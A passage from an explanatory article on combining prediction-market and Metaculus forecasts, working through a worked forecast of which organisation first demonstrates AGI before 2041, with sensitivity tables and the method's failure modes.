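| Equal weights, after correcting for Manifold's rule | 28.6 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 35.5 |

With equal weights, the result is within a quarter of a point of the ordinary average, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. Changing the weights matters a little more, moving OpenAI's probability by about two points in either direction.

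The last row removes the effect of Manifold's 2030 fallback rule. It uses invented numbers: a 40% chance that AGI arrives in time and, if it doesn't, a 35% chance that OpenAI has made the most progress, 25% for Google, 12% for Anthropic and 28% for everyone else. Removing the fallback lowers OpenAI from 29% to 19.5% on Manifold and from 25.3% to 21.0% in the pool. The pooled figure changes about twice as much as it does when a quarter of the weight moves from one platform to the other.

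### A full forecast

The run below uses the earlier question about which organisation will be the first to demonstrate AGI before 2041. A joint project counts as "another organisation". The run starts with the date because that determines the total probability to divide among the organisations.

In a copy from 20 June 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was February 2033, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2029 to June 2041. By 26 October the median was November 2030. If the distribution kept roughly the same shape, with every wait shortened by the same proportion, AGI would have about a 42% chance of arriving before 2030, 42% from 2030 through 2040, and 16% in 2041 or later, or never. Metaculus's tests include robotics, unlike the question's jobs test, so these dates may be slightly late.

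If any organisation reaches AGI, the model estimate gives OpenAI a 35% chance of being first, Anthropic 26%, Google 21% and another organisation 18%. A small lead matters more in a short race, so the run uses 39%, 26%, 19% and 16%, in the same order, if AGI arrives before 2030, and 31%, 26%, 23% and 20% if it arrives later. The difference between the two periods is roughly what the simulation gives for a one-month lead.

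The latest first-lab odds on Metaculus, from 7 June, are 21.6% for OpenAI, 26.4% for Anthropic, 33.1% for Alphabet (Google) and 18.9% for everyone else. These odds are for the right event, but only 78 people had contributed, and they predate GPT-6 Astra. The run gives them a weight of 0.3 and the model 0.7. Manifold's prices are a year old and get no weight. If someone succeeds, logarithmic pooling of the two sources, done separately for each period, gives OpenAI a 30.7% chance of being first, Anthropic 26.5%, Google 24.4% and another organisation 18.5%.

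The last input is Kalshi's April price of 44% for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030. Linking this price to the nine outcomes requires assumptions about how likely OpenAI is to make that announcement in each case. The figures used here are invented: 90% if OpenAI reaches AGI first, before 2030, 50% if another organisation does so, and 25% if AGI arrives later or never. The nine outcomes then imply a 41.1% chance of an announcement. Giving Kalshi's price a weight of 0.2 sets the target at 41.7%.

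The smallest change, measured by relative entropy, that reaches the target multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(λh), where h is the chance of an announcement in that outcome, and then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Here λ is about 0.11. The table gives the final forecast, with small differences due to rounding.

| Organisation | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | Total | Share if someone succeeds |
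|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.8% | 11.6% | 26.3% | 31.2% |
| Anthropic | 11.3% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| Google | 9.7% | 10.7% | 20.4% | 24.2% |
| Another organisation | 7.3% | 8.2% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| None before 2041 | – | – | 15.7% | – |

OpenAI is the single organisation most likely to reach AGI first, but the chance that another organisation does so is more than 50%. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic comes almost entirely from scenarios in which AGI arrives before 2030.

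### Which input matters most

Each row below changes one input and repeats the calculation. The figures are each organisation's share if someone succeeds.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 18.3% |
| Leave out the model estimate | 22.5% | 26.1% | 32.7% | 18.7% |
| Leave out Metaculus's first-lab odds | 35.4% | 25.9% | 20.9% | 17.9% |
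| Raise their weight from 0.3 to 0.5 | 28.6% | 26.4% | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| Leave out the announcement market | 30.7% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 18.5% |
| Use Metaculus's dates from June | 31.7% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 18.3% |

The model estimate matters most. Without it, OpenAI loses almost nine points and Google becomes the favourite. That estimate depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to OpenAI's past leads, so a large part of the final answer depends on a judgement that no market has tested. Anthropic's share hardly moves in any row, because the model and Metaculus happen to give it similar probabilities.

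The date forecast barely changes the shares but greatly changes the chance that anyone wins. Using the June dates raises the chance of no AGI before 2041 from 16% to 26% and lowers OpenAI's total from 26.3% to 23.5%.

### Where the method fails

By the theorem, some coherent forecast beats any given incoherent one, but not necessarily every coherent forecast does. For example, forecasts of 10% for an event and 90% against it are coherent, but if the event happens, their squared error is 1.62, about four times that of the incoherent forecasts of 60% and 50%.

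A bad input can also distort sound forecasts. Suppose the price of an OpenAI announcement rises from 44% to 60% only because its executives have become bolder, and the forecaster leaves the invented announcement rates unchanged. Even with a weight of 0.2, the calculation raises OpenAI's share from 31.2% to 34.6%. It also raises the chance of AGI before 2030 from 43% to 49%, although nothing has happened to bring AGI closer. The nine probabilities still add up to 100%, so no consistency check would reveal the mistake.

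Forecasters can look for such errors by comparing each source with the final forecast. In this run, the largest gaps are on Metaculus's first-lab question, where OpenAI is almost ten points lower than in the final forecast and Alphabet is nine points higher. The Metaculus forecasters may expect AGI to arrive later, give more weight to robotics, or rate Google's research more highly. Only the last would be a disagreement about the same event, and a newer copy of the odds would show whether that disagreement persisted after the launch of GPT-6 Astra.
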